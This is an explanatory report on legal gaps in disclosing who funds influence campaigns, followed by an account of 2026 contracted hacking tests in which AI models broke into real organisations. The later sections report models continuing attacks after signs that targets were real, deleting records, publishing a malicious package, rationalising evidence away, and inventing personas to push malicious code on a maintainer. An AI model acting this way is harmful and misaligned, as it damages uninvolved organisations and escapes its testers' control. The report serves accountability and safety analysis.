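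A platform may also identify a hidden sponsor without telling the public. Reuters reported in June 2024 that the US military had used fake accounts to discredit China's Covid-19 vaccine, at first in the Philippines, from the spring of 2020 until the middle of 2021. Facebook had spotted military accounts and complained to the Pentagon in 2020, but it did so privately, so the complaint did not inform Filipinos who were reading the posts while deciding whether to be vaccinated. Reuters identified at least 300 accounts on X that matched descriptions from former officials, and X removed them after Reuters asked about them.

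The main contractor was General Dynamics IT. Reuters reported that a Pentagon review had criticised the company for doing a sloppy job of hiding where the accounts came from. The company later won a $493 million contract to continue providing influence services. Technical traces had exposed the accounts, but Reuters needed former officials to explain who ordered them and why. A senior defence official then acknowledged the campaign, which was stronger evidence of who was behind it than any pattern of logins.

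Technical traces also fail when an operator is careful or wants somebody else blamed. A firm can rent internet addresses in another country, buy old accounts from strangers and write during a rival's usual working hours. Targets have even less evidence than the platform does. For example, the organisations attacked in the 2026 hacking tests could not tell whose model was responsible.

### How long the secrets lasted

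| Hidden arrangement | Began | Became public | Time hidden | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA funding of behavioural research | 1953 | 1975, with most of the names and payments found in 1977 | 22 years | Official inquiries, then misfiled payment records |
| Cigarette companies' control of "independent" research | 1954 | Early 1990s | Nearly 40 years | Smokers' lawsuits and a leak, confirmed by the 2006 judgment |
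| Carmakers' exhaust tests on monkeys | 2014 | January 2018 | 3 to 4 years | Lawsuit documents that reached a journalist |
| US military's campaign against China's vaccine | Spring 2020 | June 2024 | 4 years | Former officials and account data |
| Israeli ministry's alleged use of STOIC | October 2023 | June 2024 | 8 months | Platforms found the firm, and officials named the ministry |
| OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath | By November 2024 | December 2024 | About 6 weeks after launch | OpenAI allowed disclosure, and a contributor then drew attention to it |

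FrontierMath is the only case in the table where the sponsor chose when its role became public. The other sponsors were identified through people they did not fully control or records they had failed to destroy. Several cases needed two kinds of evidence, one to find the intermediary and another to connect it to the sponsor.

The table is poor evidence that sponsors now stay hidden for much less time than they used to, even though its recent cases seem to have come to light sooner. An arrangement that began in 2023 and was known by 2026 must have been exposed within about three years. Recent arrangements that will stay secret for decades are missing from the table because nobody outside knows about them yet. The arrangements also differ in what they hid. OpenAI concealed a funder's name for a few weeks, whereas the cigarette companies put their names in the newspapers and concealed what they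 were doing with the money.

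## What disclosure laws reveal about who pays for influence

Most of the sponsors in these cases came to light through leaks, lawsuits or chance. Disclosure laws require someone in the chain to name the sponsor before anyone investigates. But each law covers a particular activity, such as campaigning for a candidate or meeting an official, so an American campaign about AI policy can reach millions of people without having to name its funders.

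### Election money and a regulator without a quorum

Under the Federal Election Campaign Act, a super PAC must report everyone who gives it more than $200 in a year, and the FEC publishes the reports. A nonprofit whose main work isn't elections reports much less. If it spends money asking people to vote for or against a candidate, it must report the spending but name only the donors who gave for that purpose, so donors to its general funds usually stay anonymous.

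The Act also forbids making a contribution in another person's name. A company would break this rule if it gave a nonprofit $1 million on the understanding that the nonprofit would pass the money to a super PAC. If the company instead made a general donation and the nonprofit decided for itself to support the super PAC, the nonprofit would be the lawful donor. Both arrangements look the same in the super PAC's public reports, which name only the nonprofit. Telling them apart takes emails, bank records or testimony, which usually only an official investigation can compel.

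The FEC has been unable to open an investigation since May 2025, because it needs four commissioners to act and now has two. In the year before that, it closed 180 cases and imposed about $1 million in penalties, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026). It has imposed none since, and its backlog grew in a year from 154 cases to 307. Even the earlier penalties were small compared with the roughly $125 million that Leading the Future alone raised.

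In *Statement on One Year Without Quorum*, the commission's chair, Broussard (2026), urged the Senate in April to act on two nominees, but by October the Senate had not held a hearing on either. Ninety-five cases are approaching the five-year limit for civil penalties and will soon be too old to pursue, according to UA.News' *US election commission without a quorum for 19 months*, which summarises reporting by The Independent and the New York Times.

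Private lawsuits can partly substitute for FEC enforcement. Someone who has complained to the FEC can sue it for dismissing the complaint or failing to act, and can sue the alleged violator directly if the FEC ignores a court order. In January 2024, an appeals panel ruled that complainants cannot challenge the FEC's discretionary decisions not to enforce the law. The full court reheard the case in February 2025 but had not decided it as of July 2026, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *What Happened to End Citizens United PAC v. FEC?* (2026).

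### Paid posts by influencers

The FEC's *Internet Communication Disclaimers and Definition of “Public Communication”* (2022) applied the commission's "paid for by" requirements to general political advertising online. A year later the commission decided not to extend them to paid influencers, as Axios' *FEC signals it will not regulate political social media influencers* (2023) had reported it would. A political committee that pays a platform to show an advertisement must therefore identify itself in the advertisement, but it can pay a creator to make the same argument on the creator's own account without a disclaimer.

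The commission reasoned that creators are expressing themselves even when paid, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Federal Election Commission's Dark Money Loophole*. Commissioners Weintraub and Broussard objected. Their view is more persuasive, because the committee buys creators' posts and ordinary advertisements for the same purpose, and viewers are less likely to recognise the posts as advertising. The committee must report its spending, but its report may name only the agency that hired the creator.

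In October 2025 Campaign Legal Center's *Petition for Rulemaking to Require Disclaimers on Paid Political Communications* (2025) asked the FEC to close the gap, but the FEC cannot do so without a quorum. The Office of Senator Schiff's *PAID Act* (2026), a Senate bill from July 2026, has the same aim. It would exempt committee staff who post on their own accounts, but not those whose main job is posting, so a committee couldn't avoid the rule by putting its influencers on the payroll. The bill relies on the FEC to write the detailed regulations by 1 January 2027, and the FEC would need new commissioners first.

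Even without the influencer exemption, the FEC's disclaimer rules would not cover many videos about AI. For groups that are not political committees, the rules mostly apply to messages that ask for votes or campaign donations, or to broadcasts that name a candidate shortly before an election. A nonprofit's TikTok video about the threat from Chinese AI fits neither description.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, is stricter with influencers who promote products. Its endorsement guides require them to disclose clearly any "material connection" to the advertiser that could affect how much weight people give the endorsement. *Consumer Protection, Voter Deception*, an article in a student law review, notes that these connections include money, free goods and other benefits. A creator who receives free face cream may therefore have to disclose more than one who receives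 $5,000 for a political opinion.

The FTC may not be able to apply the guides to political messages. The guides are its interpretation of a general ban on deceptive practices in commerce, and a video about AI regulation may not be selling anything. The FTC also has little authority over genuine nonprofits, although the agencies and creators they hire are businesses. Praise for a particular chatbot would clearly be an endorsement. The lifestyle posts praising "American AI" are harder to classify, because the client was a policy group. Even where the guides apply, a plain "ad" label like the one on those posts is often enough to comply.

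### Lobbyists and foreign agents

The Lobbying Disclosure Act applies to people who are paid to contact members of Congress, their staff or senior federal officials. According to Alliance for Justice's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Thresholds 2025 Update* (2025), an organisation with its own lobbyists must register if it meets all of the following conditions:

- An employee makes more than one lobbying contact on its behalf.
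- An employee spends more than 20% of their time on lobbying over three months.
- The organisation spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter.

The public can then read its quarterly reports, which list its lobbyists, the issues they worked on and the amount it spent. The US attorney in Washington enforces the Act and can seek fines of up to $200,000.

The Lobbying Disclosure Act generally requires a registrant to name organisations that lobby through it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) defines such an "affiliated organization" as one that contributes more than $5,000 to the registrant's lobbying in a quarter and actively participates in planning, supervising or controlling it. According to the House's *Actively Participates*, active participation includes choosing lobbyists, designing strategy and "performing a leadership role in forming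 an ad hoc coalition". That last phrase comes close to describing OpenAI's part in the child-safety coalition, but the Act covers only federal lobbying and the coalition was campaigning in California.

The rule does not require a group to name a donor that pays for lobbying but stays out of the planning, however much the donor gives. If Build American AI lobbied Congress and any corporate funders helped direct that lobbying, the rule could require the group to name them. Helping direct its advertising would not count, because the Act does not treat messages to the general public as lobbying contacts.

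The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) of 1938 covers attempts to sway public opinion. It applies to people in the United States who do political or publicity work at the request or under the direction of a foreign government, company or individual. They must register with the Department of Justice, file their contracts, report what they receive and spend, and label the material they distribute with the client's name. The department publishes the filings, so a journalist may find it easier to trace a foreign company's influencer campaign than an American company's.

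FARA has gaps too. It applies to activity within the United States, so if a foreign ministry hires a foreign firm to run fake accounts from abroad, as Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs allegedly did with STOIC, there may be nobody in the country who has to register. It also exempts some commercial work, and agents who represent private foreign clients and register as lobbyists instead.

Enforcement policy has been inconsistent. The law firm Covington, in its guide *The Foreign Agents Registration Act (“FARA”)* (2026), describes how FARA has gone in recent years from a niche concern to a regular part of enforcement. In February 2025 the attorney general limited criminal charges under FARA to cases resembling traditional espionage. But the Justice Department has since issued opinions that narrow key exemptions, as Morrison Foerster's *New Advisory Opinions Expand FARA’s Reach* explains.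 Venable, another law firm, reads a September 2025 White House announcement as a sign that the government will use FARA to investigate nonprofits and philanthropies with foreign ties (*From Low Priority to High Stakes*, 2025).

In August 2026 the Justice Department said it intended to finish revising its FARA regulations, according to Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026). The revisions would widen exemptions that corporations and law firms often use and clarify how to label digital media. If both trends continue, foreign companies may be able to disclose less while charities with foreign donors come under more scrutiny.

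### California's rules on committee names and paid posts

The coalition's registered name included the words "sponsored by OpenAI" because of California's Political Reform Act. A committee's name must include any organisation that provides at least 80% of the committee's contributions or nearly all of its administrative services, or that sets its policies on raising or spending money. The committee's filings are public, and its advertisements for a ballot measure must also name its largest donors of $50,000 or more. The state's Fair Political Practices Commission enforces these rules.

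If four companies each paid a quarter of the costs, none would reach the 80% threshold, although one could still count as a sponsor if it controlled the spending. Individuals cannot be sponsors under this rule, so a billionaire who paid for everything would appear in the donor list but not in the committee's name. The advertising rules also depend on whether a message supports or opposes a candidate or measure, so private emails asking charities to endorse a set of policy proposals can fall outside them.

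Since 2024 California has also required creators to state in a post that a committee paid them to support or oppose a state candidate or ballot measure. The committee must tell them about this duty, and if a creator leaves out the disclosure, the commission can ask a court to order it. The FEC decided not to require this disclosure in federal races. California's rule would not apply to a nonprofit's video about AI policy in general.

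### Company owners after the 2025 exemption

The Corporate Transparency Act, passed in 2021, was supposed to reveal who controlled shell organisations. It required most small companies to report anyone who owned at least a quarter of the company or exercised substantial control over it. The reports went to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes office, for use by law enforcement and certain other authorised users, and were never searchable by the public.

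In March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their beneficial owners, and in August 2026 it made the exemption permanent. It also said it would delete the information Americans had already submitted, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). Only some foreign companies that register to do business in the United States still have to report, and they do not have to name American owners, as Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* explains.

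The two Delaware companies paid by Leading the Future's affiliates registered in October 2025, seven months after the exemption began, so they did not have to tell FinCEN who owned them. A report would have given investigators the owners' names, which could have led them to the suppliers that Campaign Legal Center believes the companies hide. It would not have named the companies' clients, because the Act dealt with who owns a company, not who pays it.

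### The EU regulation on political advertising

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024), which took full effect in October 2025, treats a paid message as political advertising if it is designed and likely to influence an election, a vote or the making of laws and regulations in the EU. Opinions that people express in a personal capacity are exempt unless a third party pays for them. A paid video about an AI bill would therefore usually count as political advertising.

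Each advertisement must carry a label that identifies it as political and names the sponsor and any entity that ultimately controls the sponsor. A linked notice must give the amounts paid and say whether the money was public or private and whether it came from inside or outside the EU. If someone other than the sponsor or its controller paid for the advertisement, the notice must name them too. Every advertising service provider in the chain must keep records for seven years and pass the information to the publisher, apart from very small firms for which this work is marginal. National authorities enforce the rules and can impose fines of up to 6% of annual income or turnover.

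Journalists and approved researchers can also ask an agency directly for its records, including the sponsor's identity and the sums invoiced. The agency has up to a month to answer and may give a range instead of an exact amount to protect its commercial interests. No American law discussed here gives journalists a comparable right against a private advertising agency.

The regulation uses "sponsor" more narrowly than usual, to mean the person who requests the advertisement or on whose behalf it is made. If a nonprofit orders a video, the nonprofit is the sponsor, and its donors can remain anonymous unless one of them controls the nonprofit. A donor controls it if they could exert decisive influence over it, for example through ownership, contracts or the right to appoint its board. A company that funds a nonprofit and appoints its board would probably have to be named on the label, but one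 of several donors with an informal say in the nonprofit's work probably would not.

Meta and Google responded by banning political advertisements in the EU, but some still appeared. *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation* (Carolan, 2026) reports that academics monitoring Cyprus's 2026 parliamentary election found at least 2,457 election-related advertisements on Meta's platforms. Many came from candidates' official accounts. The academics also found five anonymous campaigns that spread falsehoods in the days before the vote. They searched for the names of candidates and parties, so they would have missed an advertisement about AI policy that mentioned neither.

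Some governments were slow to set up enforcement. In March 2026 the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reported that Bulgaria had not yet chosen an authority to impose fines, five months after the rules took effect and a month before an election. The European Commission met companies and other interested groups in November to review early experience and make compliance easier, according to its *Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation* (2026).

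### The UK's register of foreign influence

Britain's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme began on 1 July 2025. Under its political influence tier, anyone a foreign power instructs to carry out or arrange political influence activities in the UK must register, according to the Home Office's *Foreign Influence Registration Scheme*. They have 28 days to register after making the arrangement. An enhanced tier covers a wider range of activities for Russia and Iran, and requires registration within 10 days and before the work starts (DLA Piper, 2026). Failing to register can be a crime.

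A foreign power means a government, its agencies or a governing party. A private American AI company can therefore pay a British campaign group without either having to register, unless a government is directing the work. The scheme also doesn't require campaign material to be labelled, so people who see a campaign have to think of searching the register to find out whether a foreign power is behind it.

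The UK's public register of foreign influence had 11 entries on 5 March 2026, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Foreign Influence Registration Scheme* (2026). The minister refused to say how many registrations the government had kept private. According to another answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Foreign Influence Registration Scheme*, the Home Office publishes enhanced-tier entries only if they involve political influence, and may withhold others for safety or national interests. Outsiders cannot tell from the 11 entries whether few arrangements exist or few people have registered.

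### Tracing a $5,000 video

Suppose an American AI company gives $1 million to an American 501(c)(4) nonprofit. The nonprofit hires an agency, and the agency pays a creator $5,000 for a video saying that Congress should override state AI laws. The video does not mention a candidate. The first row of the table shows what people could learn about this payment, and each later row changes one or more facts.

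| Version of the video | A viewer could learn | A regulator could learn | A journalist could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | Possibly that it is an advertisement, if the platform's own rules require a label | The donor's name, if the tax authority audits the nonprofit | The nonprofit's total income and perhaps the agency's name, once they know which nonprofit to look up |
| It asks people to vote for a candidate for Congress | No more than before | The contracts and donors, if the FEC had a quorum and opened a case | The nonprofit's name and spending, and the donor's name only if the donor gave for that purpose |
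| A registered California committee pays for it, to support a ballot measure | The committee's name, including any sponsor | The committee's financial records | The committee's donors and spending |
| A foreign company directs the campaign and no FARA exemption applies | The agent's and the foreign company's names | The agent's contracts and accounts | The contract, the payments and a copy of the video |
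| It concerns an EU law and is aimed at EU residents | The nonprofit's name, and the donor's if the donor controls it | The agency's invoices and the sponsor's identity | Much the same information, within a month of asking |
| A foreign government orders it, to influence UK policy | Nothing from the video itself | The details of the arrangement | The register entry, unless the government withholds it |

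In the original version, the lobbying law does not apply to the video, and the FTC could act only if it treated a policy argument as commerce. The Corporate Transparency Act would not have helped either, because even before the exemption it would have required the agency to report only its owners.

The remaining source is the nonprofit's tax return, which is public but omits donors' names. Since 2020, groups of this kind have not had to send those names to the tax authority, though they must keep them in case it asks. The return lists the nonprofit's five highest-paid contractors, but only those that received more than $100,000. An agency that only passed on fees of $5,000 per video would need more than 20 videos to exceed that threshold. With extensions, the return for 2026 may not appear until November 2027, a year after the midterm elections.

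A journalist may do better by starting with the donor. A charitable foundation has to list its grants on its own tax return, and a super PAC has to report its payments, as Leading the Future did when it gave money to Build American AI. An ordinary company has no similar duty, so the journalist's best chance there is still that someone in the chain talks.

### Free speech and donor privacy

Some people object that laws exposing donors violate freedom of speech and association. The US Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), when it protected the civil rights group's membership list from disclosure. The Court reasoned that forcing a group to identify its members can suppress it as effectively as a direct ban.

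In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the court extended this protection to donors who had not shown they were personally in danger. California had required charities to give its attorney general the names of their major donors. The state said it needed them to detect fraud and promised to keep them confidential, but it had accidentally put nearly 2,000 of the donor forms on its website. The court struck down the requirement for all charities by six votes to three. It held that a disclosure rule must be narrowly tailored to an important public interest, and found that California had collected names from tens of thousands of charities but rarely used them to start an investigation. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that the charities had not shown that most donors faced any risk.

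The court has been much more favourable to disclosure about elections. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), best known for allowing unlimited corporate election spending, eight of the nine justices upheld rules requiring political advertisers to identify themselves. They thought voters needed to know who was speaking in order to judge the message, and they did not limit this reasoning to advertisements that expressly ask for votes. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), the court upheld disclosure by lobbyists, but only after interpreting the law narrowly to cover only direct pressure on Congress. Neither ruling clearly covers a video about AI policy that does not mention a candidate, so nobody can be sure how the court would treat a disclosure law that applied to one.

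Requiring the creator to name the nonprofit that paid would be easier to defend than requiring the nonprofit to name its donors. The nonprofit has chosen to address the public, and the creator could still express the same opinion unpaid, without a label. This would not fully answer the objection, because the court has also protected anonymous political writing. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), it sided with a woman who handed out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. But she was campaigning largely for herself, whereas the creator is presenting a client's message as a personal opinion.

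After *Bonta*, courts would probably strike down a law that required every group that discusses AI to name all its donors. A narrower law could require a group to name only large donors whose money pays for political advertising. Arizona voters approved such a rule for election campaigns in 2022. It requires big spenders to name the original source of contributions above $5,000, even if the money passed through other groups first. Before a group spends a donation on campaign advertising, it must give the donor 21 days to refuse that use. A donor who refuses can stay anonymous, and the group can still use the money for research or other work.

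## The 2026 cyber tests that attacked real organisations

Disclosure laws mostly cover political messages and election money, so they would have been little help to an organisation that an AI model broke into during a test. Four AI companies have said their models did this in tests built by the same contractor, Irregular. Anthropic announced its cases on 30 July 2026, OpenAI and Meta followed within a week, and Google confirmed its own on 18 September. Irregular, formerly called Pattern Labs, is a Tel Aviv firm founded in 2023, according to Griffin and Metz in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*.

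### How a contracted cyber test works

The AI company supplies the model, usually before release and with some of its protections switched off. The Claude models that Anthropic sells come with classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block hacking attempts. Anthropic ran the tests without them to find out the most the models could do. The models still had the safety training that shapes how they behave. Anthropic acknowledges that removing the classifiers is safe only if the test environment is properly contained.

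The contractor supplies that environment and a fictional target. Irregular's report *Addressing Recent Incidents*, posted on 14 August, describes the scenario behind several of the cases. The model had to help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get sensitive data from the company's main database. The model's instructions included the target's name and the internal addresses where it should find the target.

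Irregular usually has two or three days before a release to run at least thousands of simulations on the new model and at least one other for comparison. In Anthropic's cases, a single run lasted 10 to 34 hours. People cannot read all of this as it happens, so the test's safety depends heavily on whether the network is really sealed.

### What the models did

In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name. In July, Anthropic called this the most serious of the three cases and reported that the model had taken login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic's longer analysis in September added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The July account had not mentioned any deletion.

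Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public code library. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 outside systems. One of them belonged to a security company and leaked login details, which the model used to get into the company's database. Anthropic says the model did not know this company existed when it uploaded the package.

In the third case, the test environment automatically shut down the practice target after 24 hours while an unreleased research model was still working on it. The model scanned about 9,000 other targets, broke into an unrelated company's systems, and stopped after identifying the company as real. In the fourth case, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic has studied that case less closely. The four cases took place in seven runs.

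OpenAI (2026) described one case in which a model attacked a real website with the same name as the fictional target, then found login details and used them to operate the site. OpenAI did not name the model. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* lists GPT-5.6 Sol among the models in Irregular's tests, but in its statement, OpenAI linked that model only to a separate British test. Meta said that its Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into an outside service. The company did not identify the service, but promised a full retrospective.

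Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems during tests in May. One company had the same name as the fictional target. In two other runs, the model searched the web for that name, found login details that other companies had left publicly accessible, and used them, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Google says the model stopped each time it identified the company as real.

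### When each party found out

| Case | When it happened | Who discovered it, and when | When the affected organisations heard | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: early Opus 4.6 | January | Anthropic, in August | By the September account | September |
| Anthropic: Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research model | From April, with the research model's case in June | Anthropic, 23–24 July | Anthropic sent notices on 27 July but had not reached one organisation by 30 July | 30 July |
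| OpenAI | No published date | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July | By 4 August | 4 August |
| Meta | No published date | Irregular told Meta, reportedly in late July | No published date | 5 August |
| Google | May | Irregular told Google at the end of July | By 18 September | 18 September |
| UK AI Security Institute | 25–28 July | The institute, 28 July | Some before 4 August | 4 August |

Irregular told three of the four companies about the break-ins in late July. The fourth, Anthropic, found its own cases and told Irregular on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI about the website. Irregular reports that it acted after working with a customer on the problem. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, incorrectly writes that Irregular told all four companies.

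Irregular ran the test environment but had apparently missed the problem since January. Anthropic noticed it only after searching its own records, which it decided to do when OpenAI announced that OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in a separate incident. Without that announcement, all four companies might have continued testing over an open connection.

Google confirmed its cases about seven weeks after learning of them. It did so only after the Wall Street Journal contacted it, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL’s Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report*, which summarises the Journal's story. Google told the newspaper that it had not needed to disclose the cases publicly because the model had done no harm and had stopped. It compared them to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find and report weaknesses in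 its systems.

The comparison omits that a company running a bug bounty has invited people to look for vulnerabilities, which these three companies had not done. Google did notify them and federal authorities, but other companies that hire testing firms could have used the information in August, when they were deciding what to check.

### What outsiders could not find out

Even if the two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed the intrusions, they would have struggled to find out who was responsible. They might have traced the intrusions to Irregular's test machines, but Irregular was running models for several competing clients.

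Models from several of those clients may have attacked the same organisation. Irregular wrote that different models had attacked the real domain that matched the fictional name it used, and that a few of its customers were involved. Each company then published only its own part. Counting one organisation for each of Anthropic's four cases, one for OpenAI, one for Meta and three for Google gives nine. If all four companies' models attacked the same matching domain, there could be as few as six separate organisations. There could also be more than nine, because Anthropic describes the January case as a break-in at "third parties" without giving a number.

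*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 7 August Irregular refused to tell a reporter whether clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were affected. Irregular had already told Google by then. A week later, Irregular's own report said that it had waited for "public comments from all relevant customers", but Google did not comment publicly until five weeks after that report. Either Irregular did not consider Google a relevant customer or its statement was wrong.

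Irregular withheld the number of clients and break-ins, although publishing these numbers would have identified nobody. A client may want its name withheld until it has contacted the victims, but that does not explain withholding the numbers. Irregular also could not argue that publishing them would help an attacker, because it had said there were no open issues.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to identify the victims. Naming a small company with weak security might invite other intruders. Each victim can decide for itself whether to speak publicly, provided it knows what happened and whose model did it.

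On 10 August, Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic what period its search covered and whether the three incidents were the only ones. In a second letter, Casar (2026) complained that the company's reply of 24 August had not fully answered these questions. Anthropic found the January case sometime in August, so when it replied, it either already knew of another incident or discovered it soon afterwards.

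### "Misunderstanding", "misconfiguration" and "human oversight"

In its July account, Anthropic uses *misunderstanding* and *misconfiguration* interchangeably to describe the open connection. If someone set up the network wrongly, the blame for that misconfiguration falls mainly on whoever ran it, but both companies can be at fault for a misunderstanding about what they had agreed.

OpenAI and Meta used the second word, and Meta attributed the error to Irregular by name. Irregular wrote that internet access was "unintentionally made available", which also suggests a wrong setting. Irregular used "human oversight" only for its failure to notice that its fictional company shared a name with a real domain, although CyberScoop's headline applies the phrase to the incidents as a whole.

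In another version, someone familiar with the matter told Axios that the AI companies and Irregular were not fully aligned on procedures and safeguards, so it was unclear how each side expected the "typically internet-enabled" evaluations to run (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). If so, an open connection was normal for these tests, and the mistake was telling the models they had none.

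This account comes from one anonymous source and contradicts named statements from several companies, so it deserves caution. But parts of Irregular's report are consistent with it. Irregular argues that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access, since real attackers use the internet. Its first planned improvement is a clearer process for agreeing each test's setup and assumptions with the customer, which would be an odd priority if the only problem had been a wrong setting. A written test plan from before the runs would show which explanation is correct, but neither side has published one.

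### One issue or several incidents

Irregular reported that the later disclosures were "not materially separate incidents" from the one Anthropic had announced, because they shared an underlying issue from a single evaluation scenario. Constantin finds this a useful correction to the idea that four companies had independently lost control of their models. On that reading, the main question is how AI companies manage a supplier.

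That fairly describes the cases in which several companies' models attacked the same matching domain, but not all of Anthropic's cases. Anthropic says each of its three July incidents involved a different fictional scenario, and the name clash played no part in the malicious package or in the research model's search for a new target. Irregular's report barely discusses either case.

Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident", according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Irregular gave only the number of causes, which an engineer needs to know to fix the network. A company that has lost data needs to know about its own break-in, and the public needs to know how many causes and how many break-ins there were.

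Woodward also accused Irregular of contradicting itself, since the report later links internet access to many incidents at multiple organisations. This objection is weaker, because that passage can be read as including cases outside Irregular's tests, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

His criticism of how the report explains the name clash is stronger. Irregular attributed the clash to human oversight, said that the real domain was not widely known, and warned that new domains can appear after a test has been designed. The first would be a failure to follow a procedure, the second a limit on what any check could find, and the third an accident of timing. Irregular proposes to check names again before each run, which would catch a new domain but might still miss an obscure one.

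Irregular also wrote that it had no evidence of a breach of any customer's systems. Woodward pointed out that this is probably true, but that it reassures the AI companies and does not cover the organisations their models attacked.

Irregular's best defence is that the incidents were hard to detect. A hacking test is full of hacking, so an ordinary alarm goes off constantly. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Readers cannot calculate the number of incidents without knowing how many simulations were run, but the low rate helps explain why nobody came across one by chance.

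Zack Korman, a security executive at Embroidery, called the report "full of excuses". Justin Elze, a security executive at TrustedSec, said a testing company should have solved the monitoring problem before selling its services. Elze's point is particularly hard to answer because no one had to recognise an unusual attack to find the open connection. Any internet traffic from a network that is supposed to be sealed is a warning, whatever the model is doing.

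Irregular wrote in its report that it ensured the affected organisations were notified, although The Record wrote that Irregular had not said whether it notified them. The report gives no dates and does not say who contacted the organisations. Irregular did not answer The Record's questions about the report. In September, its spokesperson told reporters that the company had taken immediate action and had fixed all known issues weeks earlier. Semafor reports that Irregular has cut off all internet access for the models it tests.

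### How far the models' own conduct mattered

In July Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software that runs the model during a test, and alignment is making a model behave as its developers intend.) The company argued that the models had been told everything around them was simulated, and that it was arguably reasonable for them to believe this. This account attributed the incidents mostly to the test environment, which Irregular had built.

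Anthropic withdrew part of this in September. It wrote that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. It now thinks that the models were reckless and that their reasoning was biased towards explanations that let them carry on.

The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each result it had received from its computer tools during the incident, without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion at only about 1% of its steps. So it could recognise the signs, but it usually explained them away or ignored the question of whether the system was real.

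Anthropic then restarted the model from points partway through the incident, with the evidence altered. When it restarted the model just before the model committed to publishing the malicious package, stronger signs of a real network raised the share of restarts in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but did not make it less likely to publish it. Telling the model explicitly that the host was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route, but in 22% of those restarts it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

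The research model had looked better in July because it stopped by itself. When Anthropic replayed the end of that run, the model stopped within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. It might have stopped later in the other replays, but the good outcome owed a lot to luck.

In another experiment with the research model, Anthropic added an instruction that allowed the model to end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model then gave up in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The test's designers might therefore have prevented that break-in by adding a sentence to the instructions, even with the same model and the same open network.

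Anthropic also identified a decision that probably made Mythos 5 worse. It had trained two versions, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible and one without. Employees found the version without them more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now calls removing the exercises a mistake. Thompson wanted investigators to look for specific decisions like this one, which Anthropic alone made.

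These findings come from Anthropic, which trained the models, and they rely on simulated replays and on other AI models to grade the answers. They are still fairly credible because they shift responsibility towards the company itself. METR is to investigate the same incidents independently.

Google took a more favourable view of its own model. Heather Adkins, its vice-president of security engineering, said that Gemini "acted appropriately", and the company did not consider the behaviour misaligned. Stopping was better than continuing, but the model had already entered systems it had no permission to use. It stopped in all three cases, which is weak evidence that it would reliably stop, because a model that stopped only half the time would produce the same result one time in eight.

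Irregular considers the incidents uninformative about any particular model because the site was easy to break into and most leading models could have done it. That may be right about the models' skill, but it does not explain why some of them, including Opus 4.7, continued after recognising that the target was real.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models in July 2026. It had deliberately given the models internet access to let them download tools as a human attacker would, so nobody could blame a misunderstanding about whether the network was sealed. It had also turned off the developers' classifiers.

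AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it says that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that this depended on people being alert.

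Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in 44 runs. The difference between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is suggestive, but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. A single agent also took most of the actions in one sustained effort.

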